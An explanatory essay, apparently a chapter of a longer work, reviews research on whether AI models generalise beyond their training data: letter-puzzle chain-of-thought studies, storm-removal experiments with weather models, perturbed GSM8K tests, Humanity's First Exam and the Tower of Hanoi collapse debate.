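In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues gave a model tasks that apply two operations in turn to a string of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and another moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The model writes down the intermediate string before its answer. This is a miniature version of chain of thought, the written reasoning that larger models produce before they answer. The table shows the share of solutions that were right in every letter, and the edit distance, which is the number of letters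 one would have to change, add or delete to get the correct solution (0 is a perfect match).

| Test | Entirely right | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of operations from training | 100% | 0 |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| Pair with one unfamiliar operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Pair with only unfamiliar operations | 0% | 0.30 |
| Two letters, after training on four | 0% | 0.38 |
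| Three letters, after training on four | 0% | 0.22 |
| Five letters, after training on four | 0% | 0.18 |
| Six letters, after training on four | 0% | 0.33 |

The scores in the middle column collapse, while those in the right-hand column decline gradually, although both are scores for the same outputs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

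Their figures for length suggest a milder failure. The models added or dropped letters to reach the four-letter length they had trained on. A model that always wrote four-letter answers but made no other mistake would have an edit distance of 0.50 for two-letter strings (two of its four letters are surplus), 0.25 for three, 0.20 for five and 0.33 for six. Zhao and colleagues report the same distances, to two decimal places, for the final answers. The models seem to have carried out the operations correctly and got only the length wrong. That is still a failure to generalise, but length never varied in the training data.

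The results for new pairs are stronger evidence against generalisation. When a model had trained on three of the four possible pairs and was tested on the fourth, it always got the first step right but almost always gave the wrong answer, because it copied a pair it knew. In another test, the model had seen two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. It gave the right answer every time but the wrong intermediate string, which was possible because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. In tests with a third operation, for which order does matter, the model got every reversed pair wrong. But with a little fine-tuning that included the missing pairs, at a rate of about 1.5 examples in 10,000, the models learned them quickly.

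Three pairs give a model little evidence that operations can be combined freely. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) used far more variety, training small transformers on 80% of the possible sequences of a given length built from six functions and testing them on the rest. Models that wrote out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on the new sequences. So even a small model can combine familiar steps in new ways, provided it writes the steps down and its training covers enough combinations.

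Models that gave only the final answer, by contrast, got none of the new sequences right when the functions were arbitrary letter-for-letter substitutions. They sometimes scored above 70% when the functions were ordinary ones, such as sorting letters or picking the most frequent letter, because different sequences of ordinary functions often give the same result. For example, sorting a word and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same letter as picking first and sorting afterwards. Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from near zero to between 70% and 80%.

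The results also depend heavily on the definition of a duplicate. When two sequences counted as equivalent only if their outputs matched on at least 95% of inputs, the answer-only models scored 84% on a test that supposedly shared nothing with training. When a match on 1% of inputs was enough, they scored 4% on the corresponding test. With only the 95% threshold, these models would have looked like good evidence of broad skill.

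Even the models that wrote out their steps did well on sequences close to the training length and worse on others. Their accuracy also fell steadily as functions appeared in positions, or next to neighbours, that had been rare in training. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, the small model trained on typo-free stories also changed gradually as more words contained a typo. The number of active internal features rose almost in a straight line, to nearly 30% above normal when every word had one. This count measures disturbance inside the model rather than success at a task.

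The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks such results do not apply to large models. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, he objects that the letter-puzzle model had only about 600,000 parameters, too few for the kind of reasoning that appeared only in much larger models. He also argues that shifting letters is computation rather than reasoning, since the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a wrong one. He adds that the study did not compare the models with people, who also do badly outside their fields.

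The current version of the letter-puzzle study partly answers the first objection. Results were similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and in fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion. Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when training included other programs that did the same job, and only slightly when training did not, though the researchers could not control for every other difference between the programs.

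But a model trained only on letter puzzles has very narrow training data, even if it has 3 billion parameters. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that more data and larger models produce generalisation to new combinations, as long as training covers enough of the range of tasks. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that the variety of the data mattered for vision models and that quantity alone was not enough. Frontier models are trained on much more varied data than any of these small models, so the small models' failures on letter puzzles are weak evidence about frontier models.

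Goedecke's objection about the task is harder to answer. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had made a similar complaint about an earlier study that trained models from scratch on arithmetic word problems. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), he called the models' training and test data extremely unnatural. Experimenters who want complete control over the data have to write data that is simpler than a permit application.

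### Practice on one kind of task

Reinforcement learning lets researchers use more realistic tasks and larger models. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers can train a model on one family of tasks and test it on others. If it also improves on the others, that is evidence of broad skill.

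Some gains from training on one kind of problem carry over to other kinds. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of automatically generated problems and tested them on others. Training on games improved results by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% in a category called cognition, although the models remained poor at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on puzzles made a 7-billion-parameter model better at mathematics but not at programming.

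Generalisation can depend on the method of training as well as the subject. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 83%. Training by imitating worked examples left the score at about 82%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 88%. The score on a harder set rose from 13% to 65%, but much of that rise may have come from putting answers in the required format, which the original model already did on GSM8K.

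Some other skills hardly improved with practice in different subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) gave models practice in mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. On the logic test, models that had practised logic reached about 97%, while those that had practised only other subjects levelled off at around 30%. Puzzle scores also improved little or not at all with practice in other subjects. The study suggests this is because logic and puzzle problems were rare in the pretraining data, so the models had little to build on.

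*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) fits that explanation. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved the models' mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Chat prompts can hardly have taught the models much mathematics, so the training probably helped them use what they had learned in pretraining. By contrast, training with a program that could only mark answers right or wrong soon stopped helping with open-ended tasks.

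The experimenters in all of these studies know what the models practised, but for most of the models they do not know what was in the pretraining data, which is a serious weakness in a test of generalisation. A gain in algebra after practice on games may mean that the skill is general, or that the model had already seen a lot of algebra and needed some practice at working carefully. In the second case, such practice would still be useful to the town if the pretraining data included plenty of building codes, but it would not help with a kind of rule that the model had never seen.

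Success on the tasks a model was trained on proves little by itself about generalisation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model deliberately built to show this. Training it on questions with one label raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered its accuracy on the same questions with another label from 40% to zero.

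### Removing the strongest storms

To rule out help from earlier training, an experimenter would have to remove a kind of case from all of the model's training data. The best example comes from weather forecasting, where AI models learn from a public reconstruction of past weather.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, used FourCastNet, a transformer that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. They removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 that contained a tropical cyclone of category 3 or above, on a scale of 1 to 5, anywhere in the world, and trained the model on the rest. They then tested it on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. If the model had learned how storms work from the weaker ones, it might have been able to predict the stronger ones.

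The experiment included two safeguards worth copying elsewhere. The first was a model trained on a dataset of the same reduced size, but with samples removed at random and the strong storms kept. This separates the effect of losing strong storms from the effect of having less data. The second was to train five copies of the model on each dataset, from different random starting points, so that the result did not depend on a single run.

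The models trained on either the full data or the randomly reduced data correctly predicted that the test storms would intensify. The models that had never seen a strong tropical storm failed entirely. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed the storm weakening. The lowest pressure they predicted was 980 hectopascals, but the actual pressure was 960 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Yet Sun and colleagues found that all versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall. Averaging accuracy over ordinary days, as most benchmarks do, would not have revealed the failure.

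The reduced data still included some pressures and winds as extreme as those of a category 5 storm, because they also occur in storms outside the tropics. Those storms did not help the model. Sun and colleagues think this is because low pressure goes closely with high wind in the tropics, while in the middle latitudes the relationship is looser and has different causes. The reduced data therefore included the extreme values without the pattern that connects them in a tropical storm.

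Another variant of the experiment removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. These models could still forecast strong storms in that basin, though less well than the model trained on all the data. They had learned from storms elsewhere, even though the model can distinguish locations on the globe. By analogy, the experiment suggests that a model trained on building codes from hundreds of other towns would give fair results on this town's code, while a model trained on no building codes at all would give poor ones.

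In a later paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) name these two ways of forecasting an unprecedented event. Extrapolation means learning from weaker events of the same kind, and translocation means learning from equally strong events in other places. They studied the April 2024 flood in Dubai, when 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated, and the training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The evidence for translocation is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining the models without those storms would have cost too much.

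A model whose skill is limited to the range of its training data can fail gradually outside that range. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on places and months in which heat, cold or wind broke the record in the training data. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while those of a conventional model based on physical equations grew much less. The AI forecasts behaved as if they had a soft upper limit near the old record. Such a limit would explain the linear growth, because a forecast that never goes above an old record of 40 degrees is at least one degree too low on a day of 41 and at least three degrees too low on a day of 43.

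Newer systems forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the versions in operational use improved on conventional forecasts in several respects. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated database of past cyclones as well as general weather data, predicts cyclone intensity better than specialised conventional models. Its developers trained it on the kind of event they wanted it to predict, so its success is not evidence that AI weather models have begun to extrapolate. It does show that a gap that looks fundamental in an experiment can close quickly once developers add the missing examples to the training data.

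Unlike a frontier language model, FourCastNet was not trained on textbooks about storms, cannot reason in words, and does not learn from corrections during a forecast. These differences could matter, so the cyclone experiment is more useful as a design for testing language models than as a prediction about them. A developer could copy it by training one model on data with a whole field removed, such as building regulation, and another on data with the same amount removed at random. A third could be trained on data missing only one country's building regulations. Removing the field would be the hardest part, because court cases, news reports and conversations between neighbours contain explanations and close equivalents of building rules, and developers' current filters would miss most of them.

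## Reworded, altered and freshly written tests

Outsiders cannot remove a subject such as building regulation from a frontier model's training data, but they can change the test. They start with questions the model answers well, then change the wording, numbers, rules or date while keeping the required skill the same. The result is the drop in score from the original questions to the altered ones.

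Suppose the original question asks whether a 7.6-metre house on Mill Lane complies with an eight-metre height limit. A tester could move the house to Elm Street, make it 8.4 metres tall, lower the limit to six metres, or use an application filed last week. A model that compares heights with limits should answer every version correctly, but one that has only learned to approve this sort of house will fail when the house exceeds the limit.

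No drop in score is evidence of broad skill, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the altered questions may be so close to the originals that training on the originals helps with both. This happened with the murder mysteries in the duplicates experiment. A small drop spread evenly over the questions may only mean that the new version is slightly harder. If skill is local, we would expect a large drop confined to certain questions, because the model can still answer those it has a method for but fails those whose answers it had stored.

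An average does not show whether a drop is spread evenly across the questions, so testers need several attempts at each question in both versions. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, about 9% of the questions will change from right to wrong between two single runs, and another 9% from wrong to right, even if the questions are unchanged.

### School mathematics, rewritten

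Most of this research starts from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that has been public since 2021. The best-known early results are for models that are now several generations old. GSM1k (2024) is a set of newly written problems in the same style. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites the GSM1k paper as attributing part of the drop in scores to memorisation.

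GSM-Symbolic, from the same year, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template fixes the solution steps and leaves blanks for names, numbers and other details. The researchers filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. The models scored consistently lower than on the originals, and the researchers suggested that the models had limited ability to reason logically.

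Those 5,000 problems come from only 100 originals, and versions of the same problem tend to be easy or hard together. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for this, and only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they allowed for that, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. Only two models showed changes for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. The re-test shows that the original conclusion was too broad, but with so few original problems it could easily have missed a real drop of a few points, so it does not show that the other twelve models were unaffected.

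All 20 of those models have fewer than 30 billion parameters. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models, up to GPT-5.1. They used language models to rewrite the stories in GSM8K problems while keeping the numbers and answers the same. For example, a plague infecting people might become a rumour spreading. They did the same to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, an older set made by rephrasing problems, changing the arithmetic and inserting irrelevant sentences. Two people reviewed each new problem. The table gives the average drop from GSM8K across 12 models, two of which were tested at two levels of reasoning effort.

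| Change to the GSM8K problems | Average drop |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | 1.2 points |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 points |
| New story | 4.0 points |
| Mixed changes (GSM-Plus) | 5.4 points |
| New names and numbers, then a new story | 8.3 points |
| Mixed changes, then a new story | 13.5 points |

Newer models did not always lose fewer points. At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 lost 9.1 points on the last set and its successor, GPT-5.1, lost 18.4.

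Part of the decline in the table comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They ran three older models on the candidate questions and discarded many of those on which all three agreed, to remove easy or redundant ones. The original GSM8K questions went through no such filter. With the strictest version of the filter, the average drop rate reached about 28%.

Some of the new questions are also harder than the old ones, or unclear. In one version, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100 and spends all but $11 on crackers and pretzels. In another, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets of fruit and vegetables and got 1% of her money back as change. The intended answer, 1,088 vegetable baskets, assumes that she started with $1,100 and got $11 back. But if she spent $1,100, she started with more and the correct answer is 1,099, so a model that answers the question as written would be marked wrong.

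Two other findings in the study suggest memorisation more directly. During quality checks, the researchers found faulty variants in which changed numbers had made the original answer wrong. Models sometimes gave that answer anyway, which is hard to explain if they were calculating from the new numbers. The drop in scores also varied with the age of the benchmark. New stories lowered the models' scores by an average of 5% on a set of reasoning tasks from 2022, by almost nothing on a logic benchmark from 2024, and not at all on a November 2025 set about describing tables in words. Models have had less opportunity to memorise the newer benchmarks, though three benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of age from that of subject.

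### Changed rules

Changing the names and story in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. A stricter test changes the method slightly. In ordinary arithmetic 36 + 47 = 83, but in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 84. Someone who understands carrying can adjust, but someone who has memorised sums will write 83. Golsefid cites a 2024 study of such "counterfactual" tasks, which also tested old models, as evidence that models can solve familiar problems by matching patterns that no longer work when the task is altered.

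Base nine is now a poor test for frontier models. It is a textbook exercise, so a model could score perfectly whether or not it generalises beyond its training distribution, and a model with a programming tool could use it to do the conversion. An invented building code avoids both problems, as long as it does not simply restate a real one.

Small changes to a situation can have the same effect as a change of rule. Singh and colleagues describe a table-setting problem in which some of the spoons had already been used to prepare the dinner. Models sometimes counted those spoons as available, giving a coherent solution to the more usual version of the problem. In the permit office, the equivalent mistake would be to measure a building from the foot of the wall, as most codes require, when this town's code measures from the street.

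### Graded changes and the collapse point

Most altered tests make a change at only one strength, so they can't show how performance varies with the strength of the change. Golsefid made seven kinds of changes, at five levels each, to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Six kinds preserve the right answer: paraphrases, typing errors, altered formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the right response is to say so. After automatic checks, 4,473 questions remained.

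The study defines a model's collapse point, for each kind of change, as the lowest level k at which

accuracy at level k < 0.8 × accuracy on the unaltered questions.

Using the model's own baseline makes it possible to compare strong and weak models. However, this definition of collapse does not require a sharp fall to near zero. A model that scored 98%, 93%, 88%, 83%, 78% and 73% over six equal steps would have a collapse point at the fifth, even though its score falls by only five points at each step.

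OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two strongest of the four models tested, had no collapse point for paraphrases, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding. The weaker GPT-4o-mini reached its collapse point at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of padding. In the original GSM-Symbolic experiments, a single irrelevant clause cut the accuracy of an earlier generation of models by up to 65%. So the weakness with irrelevant material seems to have shrunk as models improved, although none of the four models is close to today's frontier.

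All four models had a collapse point for conflicting instructions, which range from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a command presented as coming from an administrator. A model that obeys such a command may be able to do the arithmetic but follow the wrong instruction, so its failure is weak evidence about the breadth of its mathematical skill.

Averaged over all seven kinds of change, accuracy held up fairly well through level four and then fell sharply at level five. It fell from 98% on unaltered questions to 65% at level five for o4-mini, and from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much of this drop comes from how the study numbers its unanswerable questions. Level-one questions leave out necessary information, level-five questions rest on an impossible premise (such as a class of 30 pupils of whom 40 wear glasses), and the levels between contain other kinds of unanswerable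 question. The five levels therefore differ in kind rather than degree. The three commercial models flagged only 7% to 8% of the impossible premises, so if the study had assigned those questions to level two, much of the drop would have appeared there.

When a question had an impossible premise, the models usually just carried out the arithmetic. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but with the same prompt all four models objected to more than nine in ten of the questions that lacked necessary information.

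### Tests newer than the model

A contest held after a model's release offers a different safeguard, because its questions did not exist when the developer trained the model. This protection is short-lived, since later models may have trained on the questions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics contests, reported evidence of contamination for the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition. MathArena responds by adding new contests, and according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) it now includes the 2026 AIME.

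*ScienceArena* (2026), which uses science olympiads, identifies one case in which a model was clearly released before the exams it was tested on. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, and the theory papers of the international chemistry and physics olympiads followed on 10 and 21 July. Expert graders gave the model 36.71 points out of 60 in chemistry and 24.1 out of 30 in physics, just above the gold-medal reference scores of 36.6 and 23.4. *ScienceArena* adds that a release date does not prove that a model never trained on the questions, for example because a provider may revise the model without changing its name.

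If the dates can be trusted, the result rules out the crudest form of local skill, in which a model only retrieves stored answers. It is weaker evidence against the moderate form, because an olympiad paper combines known physics in a familiar format and there are decades of past papers to train on. The town's applications from last week would be new in the same limited sense to a model trained on thousands of older ones.

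Newer tests can also be harder. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a software company's blog, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on software flaws, and 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Memorisation could explain much of the 61-point drop, but the new flaws may well be harder to exploit, because the benchmark was rebuilt after the original became too easy to separate strong models. A better comparison would select old and new flaws by the same procedure, or have human experts attempt both.

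### New months, users and places

Deliberate changes to test questions may not resemble the changes that occur in real use. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied natural changes in WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the English-language requests by month, by type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light users) and by place. They then fine-tuned small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on one group's requests and tested them on another's.

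Each model was compared with a matched model that had the same starting point but was trained on requests from the test group. GPT-4o judged which response was better. This design controls for the difficulty of the requests, since both models answer the same ones.

| What changed | Similarity of requests (0 to 1) | Lost to the matched model | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
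| Type of user | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were mostly ties. Two random samples of requests would have a similarity of 0.96.

The study summarises these results as a 73% average loss, meaning that the mismatched model lost that share of head-to-head comparisons, not that its accuracy fell by that much. The judge may have preferred the other response only slightly. When the mismatch was a change of month, the two models were nearly even, partly because the matched model's data also covered all earlier months, so the two had trained on similar material.

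The lopsided results for users and places need an explanation. Requests from different types of user resembled each other more than requests from different months did, yet the mismatched models lost twice as often. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users tended to submit the same template repeatedly. They kept the training and test requests separate, but a matched model could still have trained on near-copies of the test requests, with good answers. If so, its advantage came partly from semantic duplicates, and the experiment shows how much those help a small model. Frontier models are much larger and have trained on far more varied requests, so they would probably lose much less from a change of city.

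### Humanity's First Exam

The most informative recent test of small variations, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), measures how reliably models perform very easy tasks, because models that reach gold-medal level in the university programming world finals can still fail at things most people find trivial. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Questions without pictures include simple sums and instructions to manipulate symbols by a rule.

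Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Models have no access to web search or code. Google keeps 432 of the prompts private to prevent contamination.

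Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They passed an average of 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%), where passing required every attempt at every variation to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% of prompts and 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. On a lenient version of the family score, which allows wrong answers as long as the model finds the right one within four attempts, all five leaders reached 100%, so they could do every task in the exam but did not do so every time.

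These figures also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, the model would pass 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families, but it passed 92.4%. It made an average of 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 errors per family, all of them in the 7.6% of families it failed, so those families averaged between four and five wrong answers out of 16. This is the uneven pattern, but at the top of the scale, where it lowers the ordinary score by only about two points.

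Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The main types were misjudging a position, direction or path, which caused 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects, which caused 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Since 58% of the prompts include an image, the error rate on those was roughly double the rate on the rest, or somewhat more. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. For the permit office, such errors are a risk with site plans, where the position of a wall or the number of parking spaces can decide an application.

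In May and June 2026, the researchers tested candidate seeds for the exam on five models, with four attempts each, and kept only those that at least one model got wrong at least once. The scores therefore do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, and the failure rate on a random sample of easy tasks would presumably be lower.

The filter also let in some questions by luck. If every model had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts would be 33%. Later models would then do well on that question without having improved. Questions that passed because of a real weakness are biased towards the weaknesses of those five models, which came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another developer's models might have weaknesses that the exam doesn't test.

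Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of expert knowledge, also left out questions that models could answer at the time. Scores started low but rose quickly, reaching 38.3% for the leading model, according to a January article from the University of Sydney (2026). According to the article, scores rose because developers optimised for the test. They would have risen somewhat anyway, because new models do not share all the weaknesses of the models used to pick the questions.

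The human results complicate the claim that the First Exam is easy. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, yet Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models scored. If the raters' errors were spread evenly, they would give 16 correct answers in a row about 21% of the time, although their real errors probably cluster too. Most of their errors may have been careless, but the models' careless errors also count against them.

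### Lacking the skill or lacking reliability

A model that is right nine times in ten on an unfamiliar kind of task has the skill, if guessing could not produce that score. Those successes matter most to someone judging whether the model's skill is broad or local. But a town that uses the model to process 1,000 applications a year also has to deal with the errors. The model will get 100 of them wrong, and an officer may have to check all 1,000 to find out which.

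Repetition can sometimes close the gap. If the model checks each application three times and the town takes the majority answer, a success rate of 90% becomes 97.2%:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Taking a majority vote works only if the three attempts fail independently and each has the same chance of success. It helps much less when errors are clustered, as they are in Humanity's First Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71% in the families it failed, and on a question with that success rate, a majority of three raises the rate only to 80%. If the model misreads a site plan the same way every time, all three attempts will give the same wrong answer.

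## Tests that grow longer or harder step by step

An error rate that hardly matters on short tasks can cause failure on long ones, where one mistake may spoil everything after it. Tests that change only a question's wording or numbers give little evidence about this, because the question stays about the same length. Researchers therefore keep a task's rules fixed and increase its size step by step. The degradation curve, which plots accuracy against task size, shows how large a task a model can handle and how suddenly it fails beyond that size.

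### Four puzzles

The most disputed experiment of this kind is reported in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025). Models had done worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, although people did better, which suggests that the models had trained on some of the older questions. Because this cast doubt on mathematics benchmarks, the researchers chose four puzzles that a program can generate at many sizes and check move by move.

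| Puzzle | What the solver has to do | Shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, never moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
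| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The study tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. For comparison, it also tested DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, and Claude with its long reasoning switched off. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. All of these models are now far behind the frontier.

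On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models' accuracy fell gradually and then dropped to near zero, at a size that differed from model to model.

Two further results surprised the researchers. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, even though most of their token budget was usually unused. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. When the prompt included a complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that the models only had to follow it, their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the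 models had not developed general methods of solving problems.

### How much of the collapse is real

A ten-disk tower takes at least 1,023 moves. If the probability p of getting each move right is constant, an even chance of a perfect list requires

p = 0.5^(1/1023) ≈ 0.9993

or about seven slips in 10,000 moves. A model could know the method perfectly, make fewer slips than most people would, and still fail half the time.

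Accumulated errors explain some of the collapse, but probably not all of it. Claude solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, almost every time. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or 33 times as many. If Claude's true success rate at five disks was 98% and its reliability per move stayed constant, it would succeed 51% of the time (0.98³³) at ten disks and 85% of the time at eight. Yet from eight disks on, nearly all the solutions Claude considered in its reasoning were wrong. With only 25 attempts, a perfect score at five disks is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%. At that rate, Claude would succeed 2% of the time at ten disks, which is hard to distinguish from a collapse, but still 38% of the time at eight.

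The position of the errors also counts against a constant error rate per move. If every move carried the same risk, the first error should come after the same number of moves on average, regardless of the number of disks. Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers another explanation for the failures, the limit on how much a model can write. It estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, a list for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and a list for thirteen takes 82,000, which is more than the models could write. Failures at thirteen disks or more are therefore no evidence about reasoning. The comment also considers whether a model might write out the whole list again at every step. A solution of M moves would then take about 5M² tokens, and the model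 would reach its limit at seven disks. But the models only began to fail at eight disks, so they can't have worked like that. A single list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the output limit doesn't explain why the failures began there.

The objection about River Crossing is more damaging. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a three-seat boat can carry at most five pairs across without breaking the rules, and that the Apple researchers kept this boat for larger groups. They therefore counted models as failing puzzles that have no solution. Excluding those cases still leaves the failure on the puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude's attempts at it went wrong after about four.

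The scoring also treats a list with one illegal move the same as a list of nonsense. A better test of whether a model knows the method would show it many positions from the middle of a solution, ask for the next move each time, and count the right answers. If the model got 99.9% of them right for towers of every size, the trouble would be in producing long lists. Supplying the method did not help models with the Tower of Hanoi, which already suggests this explanation, because the solution is in many textbooks and a model that already knew it would gain nothing from reading it again.

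The most interesting result for generalisation is that Claude could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing, so the number of moves alone does not determine when it fails. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are scarce on the web. This is the hypothesis of local skill, and it fits the result. However, nobody counted how often either puzzle occurs in the training data. The puzzles also require different methods, since a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas River Crossing requires the solver to search and backtrack. A fairer comparison would use an invented puzzle with a rule as simple as the Tower of Hanoi's.

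### Newer models, and models with tools

Frontier models still failed abruptly on larger puzzles in spring 2026. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, from Sudoku to Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the kind of puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and progress on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

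How much a sudden drop in success reveals depends on how quickly the number of moves grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, if a model is equally reliable on every move, each extra disk roughly squares its success rate. A model that solves 90% of towers of some height would solve 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. Once the rate is below 50%, each extra disk should therefore cut it by more than half. The number of moves grows much more slowly in Checker Jumping. Going from five checkers of each colour to six raises the minimum from 35 moves to 48, which would lower a 90% success rate only to about 87%. A sudden drop there would be much better evidence that something other than compounding errors is responsible.

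A model with a programming tool could avoid listing the moves by writing the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a few lines long and works for any number of disks. The break would disappear, but the success would be weak evidence of broad skill because the program is familiar. Success with an invented puzzle would be stronger evidence, since the model would have to work out the program itself.

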